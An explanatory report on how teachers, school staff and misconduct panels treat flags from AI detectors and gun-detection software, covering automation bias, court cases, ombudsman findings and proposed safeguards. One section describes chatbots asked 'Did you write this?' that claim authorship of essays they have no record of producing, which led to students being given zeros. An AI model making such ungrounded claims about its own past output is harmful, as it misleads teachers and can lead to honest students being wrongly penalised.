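High scores can discourage people from checking flags carefully. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, but made less effort themselves when a prediction was confident. If teachers behave the same way, they will be least careful when checking a flag with a score of 98%, even though that flag is the most likely to lead to an accusation.

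### Lack of time and evidence that nobody can inspect

Automation bias led the pathologists to give up a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments, with or without a time limit, but their errors were larger when they had to hurry. This result is tentative because there were only 38 such cases.

The effort needed to correct a mistake also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. For a teacher, accepting a flag may take one click, while disputing it means finding drafts, arranging a conversation and explaining the decision.

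*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone, but can increase it in other cases. A plagiarism report makes checking easy because it shows the matching sources, whereas an AI-writing report highlights sentences without giving the reader anything to check them against.

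### Unequal blame for the two kinds of mistake

A reviewer who dismisses a real gun may face an investigation and have to live with a child's death, while one who forwards a picture of a snack or a clarinet can leave the decision to somebody else. The earlier rule for sending police was based on the harm of a false alarm relative to the harm of ignoring a gun, and a reviewer may weigh blame in the same way. Suppose that ignoring a gun does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm but brings the reviewer 100,000 times as much blame as a false alarm would. The school would want a response whenever the chance of a gun exceeds about 0.1%, but the reviewer would protect himself by forwarding anything above 0.001%.

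In academic cases, markers can have an incentive to do nothing, because reporting a student creates extra work and they may have to defend the accusation. This could be one reason why markers reported so few of the planted papers. When someone acts on a false flag, however, the student suffers most of the consequences. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) analysed 3,789 Reddit posts about AI in high schools. Posts that discussed detectors were more likely than others to express negative emotion, by 19 percentage points in student communities and 13 overall. Only 204 of the posts came from student communities, and people with a grievance are more likely to post.

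The evidence is mixed on whether making reviewers answerable for both kinds of mistake would stop them from treating a flag as fact. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

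### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that fit existing beliefs. After a system flags a student's writing, a teacher may see tidy paragraphs as a sign of AI use and a nervous answer as a sign of guilt, even though honest students also write tidily and get nervous.

An experiment with fingerprint examiners shows how a computer's ranking can direct attention. Police software compares a print from a crime scene with a database and lists the closest matches in order. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes the experiment, in which researchers shuffled these lists before the examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first, although its position meant nothing.

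The evidence from marking is less consistent. The admissions officers gave lower marks for quality to essays they suspected of being AI-written. But in the study by Perkins et al., the papers that markers reported averaged 51.7 and those they did not report averaged 52.6, so suspicion seems to have had little effect on grades. One marker complained that a planted paper lacked "personality". The researchers could not tell whether the marker had noticed this independently or had looked for faults after seeing Turnitin's score.

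A flag can also end an inquiry before any contrary evidence arrives. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes the case of Ostovitz, a student in Prince George's County, Maryland, whose work was flagged by a detector. She wrote to her teacher through the school's online platform, saying she had not used AI and asking the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher did not reply, lowered her grade, and later told her mother that they had never seen the message. The district said that the teacher had used the detector independently and that staff training advises against relying on such tools.

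### Reviewers who rely on one another

If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 10% of false alerts and judge independently, only 1% get past both. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, 10% still get through, and the school becomes more confident without catching any more false alerts.

In Skitka's experiments, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which is realistic because most school staff who check alerts have other work too. In her experiment with students working alone, those who felt that the automated aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

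People can also leave the checking to one another. Fifteen people received the alert at Kenwood High School, and each could assume that someone else was checking it. The company's reviewers could rely on the school to check it, and the police could rely on both.

### How doubt disappears between the software and the police

Each time people pass on an alert, they tend to say what it was about but not how likely it was to be wrong. The Kenwood principal's report to the police did not mention that reviewers had cancelled the alert, whereas the dispatchers in Oviedo passed on their doubt in time.

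The person who receives an alert may also count the same evidence twice. An officer may reason that the software detected a gun and that a trained reviewer agreed. If the reviewer forwards anything that could be a gun, that agreement adds very little evidence. When a teacher refers a flagged essay to a misconduct panel, the panel may treat the referral as the teacher's own judgement of the writing, though the teacher may have relied entirely on the score.

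Honest witnesses can make this worse by misremembering what they saw. The pilots whom Mosier and her colleagues tested sometimes remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared on their instruments. A reviewer who makes the same mistake would give the police a false account that seems to confirm the flag.

### Alarm fatigue

People can also trust alerts too little, which is the alarm fatigue mentioned earlier. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites several experiments in which false alarms harmed trust and performance more than misses did. But most of these experiments used difficult detection tasks, and when the mistakes were easy to see, false alarms and misses harmed trust about equally.

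Designers often accept frequent false alarms to avoid misses. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, describe this choice in underwater mine detection and warn that many false alarms may reduce operators' trust in the system.

Lowering a detection system's threshold to catch more threats can mean that fewer are stopped. In a hypothetical example, gun-detection software catches 80% of visible guns and staff respond properly to 95% of its alerts, so together they stop 76% of the guns. If a lower threshold raises the software's share to 90%, but the extra false alerts cut proper responses to 70%, the combined rate falls to 63%. A school that measured only the software's detection rate would see an improvement.

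The same system can produce both automation bias and alarm fatigue, probably in different people. Safety staff who handle thousands of alerts learn that nearly all are false, and may eventually dismiss a real one. A principal or police officer who rarely sees an alert hasn't learned this, and is more likely to believe a false one.

### Asking a chatbot whether it wrote an essay

Some teachers ask a chatbot whether it wrote an essay instead of using a purpose-built detector. In May 2023, The Washington Post reported that an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce had pasted students' essays into ChatGPT twice and given zeros to those that ChatGPT identified as its own both times. The university later cleared several students, while one admitted using ChatGPT.

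A chatbot normally has no record of what it has written for other people, because each conversation is separate and writing an essay does not store a copy in the model. Some chatbots can look up a user's earlier chats, but a teacher's account doesn't include a student's chats. When a teacher asks "Did you write this?", the chatbot generates a plausible reply, and "yes" may be plausible for any competent essay.

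Suppose a chatbot claims to have written 70% of essays, regardless of who wrote them. In a class with 10 AI-written essays and 90 student-written ones, it will claim 7 of the AI-written essays and 63 of the student-written ones. One in ten of those 70 essays is AI-written, the same proportion as in the whole class, so the teacher has learned nothing. Asking again doesn't help, because the chatbot is still equally likely to claim either kind.

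However, in the tests by Desai and colleagues described earlier, one of the newest models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was about as accurate as Pangram. It judged the writing without any memory of having produced it. A good model can therefore provide evidence about a text when someone asks it to classify the style and has measured its errors. A teacher who casually asks whichever chatbot is at hand has no such measurements, and a chatbot that replies "Yes, I wrote this" still has no record of having done so.

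### Whether human oversight works

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they require people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. He also argued that such policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show that a tool is appropriate and that the planned oversight works before they adopt it, and to submit that case to public review.

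Green wrote about government in general, but his argument applies to much of what happens in schools. Vendors leave the decision to the client, while instructors may assume that a university would not pay for an unreliable product. Alberdi et al. (2009) add that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests the user is at fault. Errors have several causes, and training or new procedures do not address all of them.

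Arguably, people treat flags as facts under particular conditions, which institutions can change. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for training and responsible use of detectors instead of outright bans, with rules agreed on by the institution rather than left to individual instructors. Review has also prevented many mistakes with Omnilert's gun alerts and, according to the California bar, with its exam flags. A teacher named Grady told WBHM in *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* that he asks flagged students for an explanation if they also seem to have spent little time writing, and that about 75% admit using AI.

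These successes don't fully answer Green. Reviewers may discard nearly all flags and still pass on thousands of false ones, as happened in Baltimore County. People also don't always do better with AI than without it. In a study of teams checking whether social-science findings could be reproduced, AI-assisted teams outperformed AI-led teams but not human-only teams (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026).

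Much of the disagreement depends on whether the reviewer can obtain new evidence. A guard at a weapon scanner can settle the matter by opening the bag. A counsellor can ask a student about a worrying poem, though the answer may be less conclusive. An instructor with only a finished essay and a score can do little except agree or disagree with the software, and Green's objection is strongest in this case. Drafts or a conversation about the essay would give her new evidence and put her closer to the guard's position.

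Even with good evidence, a reviewer needs time to examine it and the freedom to reject the flag. The people who act next also have to learn of the rejection. At Kenwood, the review was quick and correct, but it did not stop the police.

A school can test whether its own reviewers meet these conditions. Perkins et al. planted AI-written papers to see how many markers would report. A school could instead give its reviewers essays written by students, with false AI scores of 90%, and make sure no accusation reaches a student. If reviewers reported 15 of 20 essays, their review would stop only a quarter of the false accusations.

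## Misconduct hearings, appeals and lawsuits over AI accusations

Some instructors lower a student's mark as soon as they see a flag. In a formal university case, the instructor usually refers the accusation to an integrity office, which notifies the student, and an officer or panel decides whether misconduct took place. Sanctions range from a workshop to expulsion. A student who disagrees can appeal within the university and, if that fails, may be able to complain to an ombudsman or go to court.

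The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for England and Wales, reviews complaints after a university has made its final decision. The OIA's *Casework note* describes how universities should handle suspected AI use. They should tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why the university thinks so, and share all the evidence, including any detector report. The burden of proof is on the university. If it finds misconduct, it should give its reasons and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough.

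### What "more likely than not" allows

Universities commonly decide these cases by whether misconduct is more likely than not, a standard known as the balance of probability or, at American universities, a preponderance of the evidence. It is much lower than the standard of clear and convincing evidence that the California bar required.

If a panel applied the more-likely-than-not standard to a flag alone, the verdict on each student would depend on how many classmates had cheated. In the first essay example, where one essay in ten is AI-written, about 90% of the detector's flags are correct, so the panel would find against all 90 flagged honest students along with the 800 whose essays were AI-written. Where only one essay in a hundred is AI-written, about 45% of the same detector's flags are correct, and the panel would clear everyone. Raising the standard to 80% would not protect the 90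 honest students in the first example, who need a panel that looks for evidence about their own work.

### When the student has to prove innocence

A student can end up having to prove that they wrote their work, even where the rules put the burden of proof on the university. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), part of a series of anonymous case summaries, describes an international student whose coursework Turnitin had flagged. The university called the student to a viva, an oral exam on the submitted work, without sharing its evidence beforehand. It decided that the student had not shown that they understood the work well or that they had written it, and gave a mark of zero.

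The student said they had trouble recalling the work because a lot of time had passed since submission. They had also used Grammarly, and believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. The OIA upheld the complaint. The viva had tested the student's knowledge of the subject but had given them no chance to explain how they did the assignment. Doing badly in a viva does not prove that a student submitted a chatbot's essay, since a nervous student who wrote their own essay months ago may also do badly.

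Accused students mostly defend themselves with records of their work, such as notes, drafts and a document's version history. The ABA Journal describes an American law student whose university accused her of using AI to write an appellate brief. She had spent eight weeks on the brief and kept extensive documentation, including her instructor's feedback. The university dismissed the case. Records that show an argument changing over weeks are strong evidence that the student wrote the work. A lack of records is much weaker evidence of cheating, because some honest students write an essay in one sitting or delete their notes.

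Some universities have reached a decision before hearing from the student. In Times Higher Education's *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI*, a lawyer describes a law student who learned of the accusation and the penalty in the same email. The markers had already given her zero, and the offence was on her assessment record. The lawyer argues that this broke natural justice, which requires that people have a chance to answer a charge before anyone finds them guilty.

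The OIA's summaries include five cases in which a university accused a student of using AI.

| Student | Evidence against the student | The OIA's main concerns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report; comparison with earlier essays | The panel did not properly consider the student's planning, or share all the essays it used for comparison | Complaint upheld |
| International student | Turnitin flag; viva | The student saw no evidence beforehand, and the university relied on the viva alone | Complaint upheld |
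| International student | Turnitin flag; viva | The panel misreported what the student said and did not look at drafts | Partly upheld |
| Postgraduate | Turnitin flag; false references | The university did not explain why it rejected the student's drafts and explanations | Settled |
| Dissertation student | Admission of AI use in a viva | None | Not upheld |

In the first case, the detector had previously flagged another of the student's essays, and the university had agreed that the student had not used AI for it. The student argued that this showed a bias against their writing style. After the OIA recommended a new decision, the university found no misconduct. Of the five published summaries, only this one reports that the university cleared the student. An ombudsman who upholds a complaint usually sends the case back to the university, which may reach the same decision again.

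In the third case, the university said the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA found that, according to the full transcript, the student had said they used Google to find synonyms. The panel also had not considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem (2026) writes in *Catching the wrong students* that a substantial body of research shows that it is. The evidence on current commercial detectors is more mixed, but the panel should have considered the possibility. The OIA let a separate finding of collusion stand because another person had given the student more help than the university's proofreading policy allowed.

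False references, as in the fourth case, are often better evidence than a detector's score, because anyone can check whether a source exists. The student in that case said they had probably recorded the references wrongly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA did not decide whether this was true, but it was concerned that the university had not said why it found the explanation unconvincing.

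Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which reviews the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, finds that universities increasingly rely on students' declarations, admissions and vivas (oral exams), with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. A university that relies on what a student said in a viva needs an accurate record of it. In the synonym case, only the full transcript exposed the mistake.

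### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University in New York in 2024 and joined a support programme for students with conditions such as autism. That November he submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%.

The account below follows the 2026 judgment in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* by the Supreme Court, Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name. Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written, and he sent the results to the university. On December 3, the academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, told Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or he would be unable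 to register for courses.

The next day Oelze emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, its system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Oelze had meant his report as a referral, but the officer treated it as a finding. Newby appealed. LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that the evidence met the university's standards.

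Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding on January 28, 2026, and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. She found that Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. She also found that Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, although its code of conduct promised he could, and that LaCombe had not considered the other detectors' results. LaCombe had also decided the appeal against his own determination, which in her view made the right to appeal meaningless.

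The detector was central to this case. Newsday reports that Adelphi told the court Turnitin was reliable and accurate, and that Oelze had also relied on the essay's content and his experience of grading thousands of papers. The judge did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate or who had written the essay. Newby's two favourable detector results were not strong evidence of his innocence, since many detectors miss AI text, but the university ignored them after promising him a meaningful hearing.

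### Yang v. University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang was a third-year doctoral student in health economics when the University of Minnesota expelled him in 2024. He had taken an exam that allowed class materials but banned AI. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that four faculty members graded the exam and suspected he had used AI. One entered the exam questions into an AI program and saw similarities between its answers and Yang's.

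Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response. The university told him he could accept expulsion or have a formal hearing, and he chose the hearing. An advocate represented him, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. The panel unanimously concluded that he had more likely than not used AI.

Over Yang's objection, the university submitted material that included an AI-probability score, but the panel did not rely on detector evidence. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in his testimony. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on February 2, 2026. It found that substantial evidence supported the panel's decision, and that Yang had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months before a full hearing.

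So this is not a case of a university expelling someone over a detector's score. But the remaining evidence could also be wrong, since people vary a lot in how well they recognise AI writing. Good answers to the same question tend to share facts and structure, so similarity to a chatbot's answers is stronger evidence if other students' answers are less similar. The graders did have the advantage of knowing the subject, and a panel can check whether sources are irrelevant. The court left the panel to decide how much weight to give the evidence.

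Yang also sued in federal court, which dismissed the case on October 31, 2025. According to the law firm LCW's summary, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, the court found that detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal satisfied due process. It also found his procedural claims premature because he had not used every remedy available under Minnesota law. The dismissal was without prejudice, so it did not bar him from suing again. Some of his other lawsuits were still open in February 2026.

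### What judges review

The judges in Newby's and Yang's cases did not independently decide who wrote the disputed text. New York State courts defer to colleges because academic decisions involve "highly specialized professional judgment". They ask whether a college substantially followed its own rules, and whether its decision was arbitrary or made in bad faith. A public university such as the University of Minnesota must also provide constitutional due process, which generally means notice of the charges and a real chance to respond.

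This explains much of the difference between the two results. Adelphi lost because it had promised students certain rights and did not provide them. Minnesota held a long hearing, so Yang had to show that no reasonable panel could have reached its conclusion, or that the hearing itself was unfair. He complained that he was interrupted, held to time limits and given a link to AI-generated evidence only at the end. The court did not think any of this violated the university's procedures or his rights.

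An accused student may therefore have good evidence that a detector is unreliable and still lose, if the panel also relied on something else. A student who wins in court on procedure may not get a ruling that they are innocent. Newby's win should encourage other students whose universities skip steps required by their own rules, but it was a trial court decision, so other New York judges do not have to follow it.

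A University of Michigan student sued the university on February 9, 2026, after it disciplined her for unauthorised use of AI in course papers. It had put her on probation and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She has generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and alleges that people could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for signs of AI. She claims the university violated disability law and her right to due process.

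In July 2026, Judge Laurie Michelson refused to let the student sue under a pseudonym, but did not decide whether the discipline was lawful. The magazine Reason, which reprints parts of the ruling, does not mention a detector. If the main evidence was an instructor's suspicion about her writing style, a ban on detectors would not have helped her.

University appeals can go further than lawsuits because the people who hear them may reconsider the evidence. In October 2026, a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work, according to Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*. A senior at the University at Buffalo was accused of cheating on three assignments because of Turnitin's detector. She convinced the university that she had not cheated, the ABA Journal reports, and then started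 a petition against its use of Turnitin that gathered more than 1,000 signatures.

### Thousands of referrals at Australian Catholic University

Individual cases are poor evidence of how often universities accuse honest students. The largest set of figures comes from Australian Catholic University (ACU), which has nine campuses. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the broadcaster ABC, reports that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI.

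Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said the university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If only 600 of the 6,000 referrals were unrelated to AI, there were at most 600 confirmed breaches of other kinds, and so at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches in all. With 1,500 dismissals, that means about 3,300 referrals ended some other way, perhaps with a warning or a different charge. If they did not, either the number of referrals or the share related to AI must be too high.

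Taken at face value, the figures mean that ACU dismissed 1,500 of 6,000 cases. Some students in those cases may have used AI without leaving enough evidence to prove it, and some whose cases the university upheld may have been innocent. ACU will not say how many students it wrongly accused.

The university and the broadcaster also disagree about how much ACU relied on the detector. Broadley said ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Bergin reports that emails and other documents show ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The software marked one paramedic student's essay as 84% AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent back a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

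The same student gave ACU dozens of pages of evidence. ACU's integrity officers had asked students for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories. "They don't have a search warrant," the student said, but students complied because they feared having to repeat a unit. Broadley said the university no longer makes these requests. ACU stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective, though internal documents show it had known of problems for more than a year.

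### What ombudsmen's figures show

Few disputes reach an ombudsman. The OIA received 4,234 complaints in 2025, of which about 210 (5%) concerned academic discipline of any kind. It decided that 61% of the academic disciplinary complaints it closed were not justified. It says AI has been a major concern for universities but not a fast-growing part of its own work.

Those figures suggest that many universities follow a defensible procedure in the cases that reach the OIA, but they are a poor guide to how many accusations are false. The OIA suggests that students who receive a light penalty may be less likely to complain, and its data cannot show how much AI use universities miss.

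Australia's National Student Ombudsman (2025) received 1,470 complaints in its first five months, from February to June 2025. Academic misconduct accounted for 86 (5%) of the issues students raised, but the published breakdown does not separate AI cases from others. Like the courts, the ombudsman does not review academic judgement, but it can examine whether a university handled a complaint or appeal fairly.

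### The costs to accused students

An accusation can do a student serious harm even if the university later drops the case. Madeleine, a nursing student at ACU, was accused during her final-year placement, while she was applying for graduate jobs. The university took six months to clear her and marked her transcript "results withheld" in the meantime. She believes this was part of the reason she did not get a graduate position, though employers might have rejected her anyway. Most nursing employers want applicants to have completed a graduate year. ACU admitted that its investigations had not always been timely and said it regretted the effect on some students.

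Going to court adds more delay and expense. It took Newby almost 14 months to remove a finding whose formal sanction was a workshop. He also asked the court to make Adelphi reimburse his tuition and related costs, but the judgment did not grant this. The Michigan student must either drop her claims or let public records link her name to a cheating accusation and to information about her mental health.

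For international students, a misconduct finding can also mean having to leave the country. According to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*, Yang lost his student visa when he was expelled. The National Student Ombudsman explains that when students don't meet academic requirements, university procedures can lead to the loss of their enrolment and then their visa. It heard from many international students who were distressed or in poor mental health because of these procedures. Most of those complaints were about poor academic performance, but a student removed for misconduct could also lose their visa.

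Fear of accusation affects many more students than accusations do. In the Higher Education Policy Institute's 2026 survey of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates (Stephenson and Armstrong, *New HEPI and Kortext Report*), 42% said fear of being accused of cheating put them off using AI (The Star, *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests*, 2026). As noted earlier, 94% of those surveyed use AI for assessed work, so at least 36% must belong to both groups. Most students who reported the fear therefore still use AI, but the fear may limit what they use it for, including uses that their courses allow.

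The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* quotes a student who had never used AI but still described a "constant worry that my work will flag AI detection." In a separate survey of more than 2,300 UK students, 75% of those who used AI reported "some level of stress" about a false flag, according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’*. The share was 81% among international students and 74% among domestic ones. Because that wording covers everything from a passing thought to a serious problem, the figures show that the worry is common but not how harmful it is.

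Worried students may also change how they work. Jason Turchin, a lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal, advises them to keep their search history and a record of all their edits, which is sensible and takes little effort. It would be worse if honest students began to reword good sentences because a detector might flag them. Surveys about anxiety don't measure how many students do this.

### Why universities pursue these cases

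Universities have good reasons to investigate. In the HEPI survey, the share of undergraduates who said they had put AI-generated text into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. These figures are self-reported, so the true share could be higher, although some courses allow such text. In an Edinburgh Napier University study, 67% of students who used AI in their degree said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to, while 5.2% of habitual users said they used it despite such instructions always or most of the time (Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*).

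Turnitin's data for Australia support the same conclusion. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) reports that 10% of the submissions contained more than 80% AI-written text, and that a high score may reflect use the student disclosed. Borek, a senior director at Turnitin, writes in *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem* (2026) that heavy, inappropriate use "remains a minority behaviour", and that students need rules clear enough to show when they have broken one.

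A minority can still be a lot of students, and universities are likely to miss many of them. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites research for England's higher-education regulator that drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. The research concluded that students can frequently use AI in ways that nobody can reliably detect, and that AI tools can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard. Goldbach sells software that records how students write, so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the research came from the regulator and a partner organisation.

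Investigations can also be fair. In the dissertation case in the table, the student told the examiners that AI had helped write the work. The university required students to declare any AI use, and this student had not. The panel considered the student's notes and responses as well as the admission, and gave a mark of zero. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty. The OIA found the decision reasonable, partly because the university had already explained its rules to the student in an earlier misconduct case.

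The OIA has also rejected a complaint from an MBA student who said that a detection tool had found AI-generated text in the feedback on a dissertation. The university replied that the markers had not used AI and had followed a set template. A detector's flag alone is not enough to prove AI use, whether by a student or a marker.

Universities that drop every case they cannot prove also do some harm to honest students, who compete with those who cheated for grades, scholarships and jobs. Goldbach argues that if employers stop trusting degrees, the students who did their own work lose the most. In the first essay example, if the course bans AI, punishing every flag would punish 800 students who used it and 90 who did not. If the university instead required corroboration, and found it in 60% of the real cases and, by mistake, in 5% of the false ones, it would punish 480 students who used AI and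 four or five who did not. About 85 honest students would escape a false finding, and 320 others would keep marks they had not earned.

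## Safeguards between a flag and a decision

A school can catch a false flag at several points before it leads to punishment. Each safeguard takes staff time or money, or lets some real misconduct go unpunished. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards in schools, so much of the evidence comes from cases where one was missing. Those cases show how the harm happened, but not how often the safeguard would have prevented it.

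### Testing a detector on local work

A vendor measures its error rate on its own collection of texts, and a school's students may write differently. A school can check how often the detector wrongly flags its own students by running it on work it knows AI didn't write. Reagle did this in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, using seven years of reading responses from a course on digital communication. Pangram rated all 278 responses from before ChatGPT's release as human-written. Checking the full sample, about fifty responses a semester, cost around $30.

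A detector that flags no honest texts in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no flags among n honest texts is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. After 278 honest texts with no flags, the true rate could still be about 1.1%. A school would need about 3,000 honest texts with no flags to rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

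An average can also hide a high rate for one group of students. Garland proposes an audit in five steps:

1. Collect writing that students certainly did themselves, and sort it by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of assignment.
2. Run the detector on each group's texts and record the share it flags.
3. Run it on AI-written answers to the same assignments, and report the detection rate beside each group's false-positive rate.
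4. Repeat this for every type of assignment. A 500-word summary of a set article leaves people and machines less room to differ than a personal reflection does.
5. Use the detector only for the groups and assignments where it passes, and set a separate threshold for each group.

Setting separate thresholds for native and non-native speakers is hard to defend, because the same essay could lead to an accusation if a native speaker submitted it but not if a non-native speaker did. A university could avoid this by not using the detector on any assignment where one group's false positive rate is too high.

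The audit also needs a lot of essays. Testing 300 for each combination of four language groups and three assignment types would take 3,600. Even then, if the detector flagged three essays in one group and nine in another, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven, so small colleges would have to pool their results.

Essays from before ChatGPT are the safest source of honest writing, but they get older every year, and today's students may write differently. Supervised writing is newer but usually shorter and more hurried. Karr and colleagues add that an institution must follow privacy law before it uploads students' work to an outside company. It should also repeat the audit after a major software update, because the old results came from a different version of the detector.

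European law now makes it easier to check AI systems for harmful bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amendments to the EU's AI Act on the Future of Life Institute's website, includes a new article that lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary for such a check. The article does not require schools or other users of AI systems to run these checks.

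### What a flag should say, and when it should appear

Clear wording can stop a teacher from reading "98% AI" as a 98% chance of guilt. A notice might read: "The software flagged this text. In our tests, it also flagged 1 in 200 essays that students wrote themselves. A flag does not show what help the student had or what the course allowed." Adding the notice takes almost no effort once a school has done the testing. It may not help much alone, because putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

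The threshold should reflect the harm of each kind of error. The rule given earlier for sending police also applies to accusations. If a university considers a false accusation 20 times as harmful as a missed case of cheating, it should accuse a student only when the probability of cheating exceeds 20/21, or about 95%.

If one essay in ten is AI-written and the detector catches 80% of those, correct flags outnumber false ones by more than 20 to 1 only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.44%. If only one essay in a hundred is AI-written, the rate must be below about 0.04% to achieve the same ratio. A university can accept a higher rate if a flag leads only to a friendly question.

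A higher threshold does little to protect students whose course allows AI polishing. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent AI-polished abstracts that it flagged fell only from 85.1% to 79.8%.

### Reviewers who see the evidence before the score

The experiments described earlier hint that people resist wrong advice better when they have already given their own answer.

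For essays, the marker can grade the work and note any concerns before opening the detector's report. At one extra minute per essay, this would add about 167 hours for 10,000 essays. Alternatively, the flagged essays can go to a second reader, mixed with an equal number of unflagged ones and without any scores. With 890 flags, that reader would have 1,780 essays to judge, which would take about 297 hours at ten minutes each. The second method takes less time only if the university has far fewer flags or checks just a sample.

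A reviewer of gun alerts knows that the software has flagged something, but the screen can still be designed to hide the probability and show the video clip before the frame that caused the alert. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that school officials look at the underlying evidence themselves and that districts train them to recognise automation bias. Such training helped only a little in Skitka's second experiment.

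Reviewers need paid time and the authority to reject a flag without asking permission. They should write down what they saw and why they decided as they did, so that a misconduct panel can tell whether a referral contains a teacher's own judgement of the writing or only repeats the score. These notes take a few minutes per case and give the people hearing an appeal a record to examine.

### Evidence before any penalty

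Even a correct flag can't establish misconduct unless the student broke a rule that already existed. Palmer (2026), in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?*, reports that academics have reached no consensus on what separates acceptable AI-assisted writing from dishonesty, although a majority of faculty use AI tools themselves. Instructors therefore need to specify in advance which uses of AI each course allows.

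The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* says instructors who choose to use Pangram should assure students that a score alone will not determine whether they used AI inappropriately. The instructor should talk to the student about how they worked and gather more information before drawing any conclusion. Garland also rejects scores as the only evidence, as do Karr and colleagues, who suggest reviewing drafts, revision histories, declared AI use and the author's explanation.

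Flags from other systems need different corroboration. After an exam flag, the investigator should watch the whole stretch of video and check for technical faults. If a message is flagged, they should read the rest of the conversation. If a recording is suspicious, they should get the original file and an account of where it came from.

Requiring corroboration protects honest students but lets some cheats go, as in the earlier example, where 320 kept marks they had not earned. Disclosure has a much smaller downside. The student should receive the rule, the full detector report and any essays used for comparison, with enough time to prepare an answer. In the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's case of the autistic student, the university found no misconduct once it had reconsidered the evidence properly. Until it reaches a finding, the university should avoid measures that act as penalties,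 such as withholding a transcript from someone who is applying for jobs.

### One essay flag from start to finish

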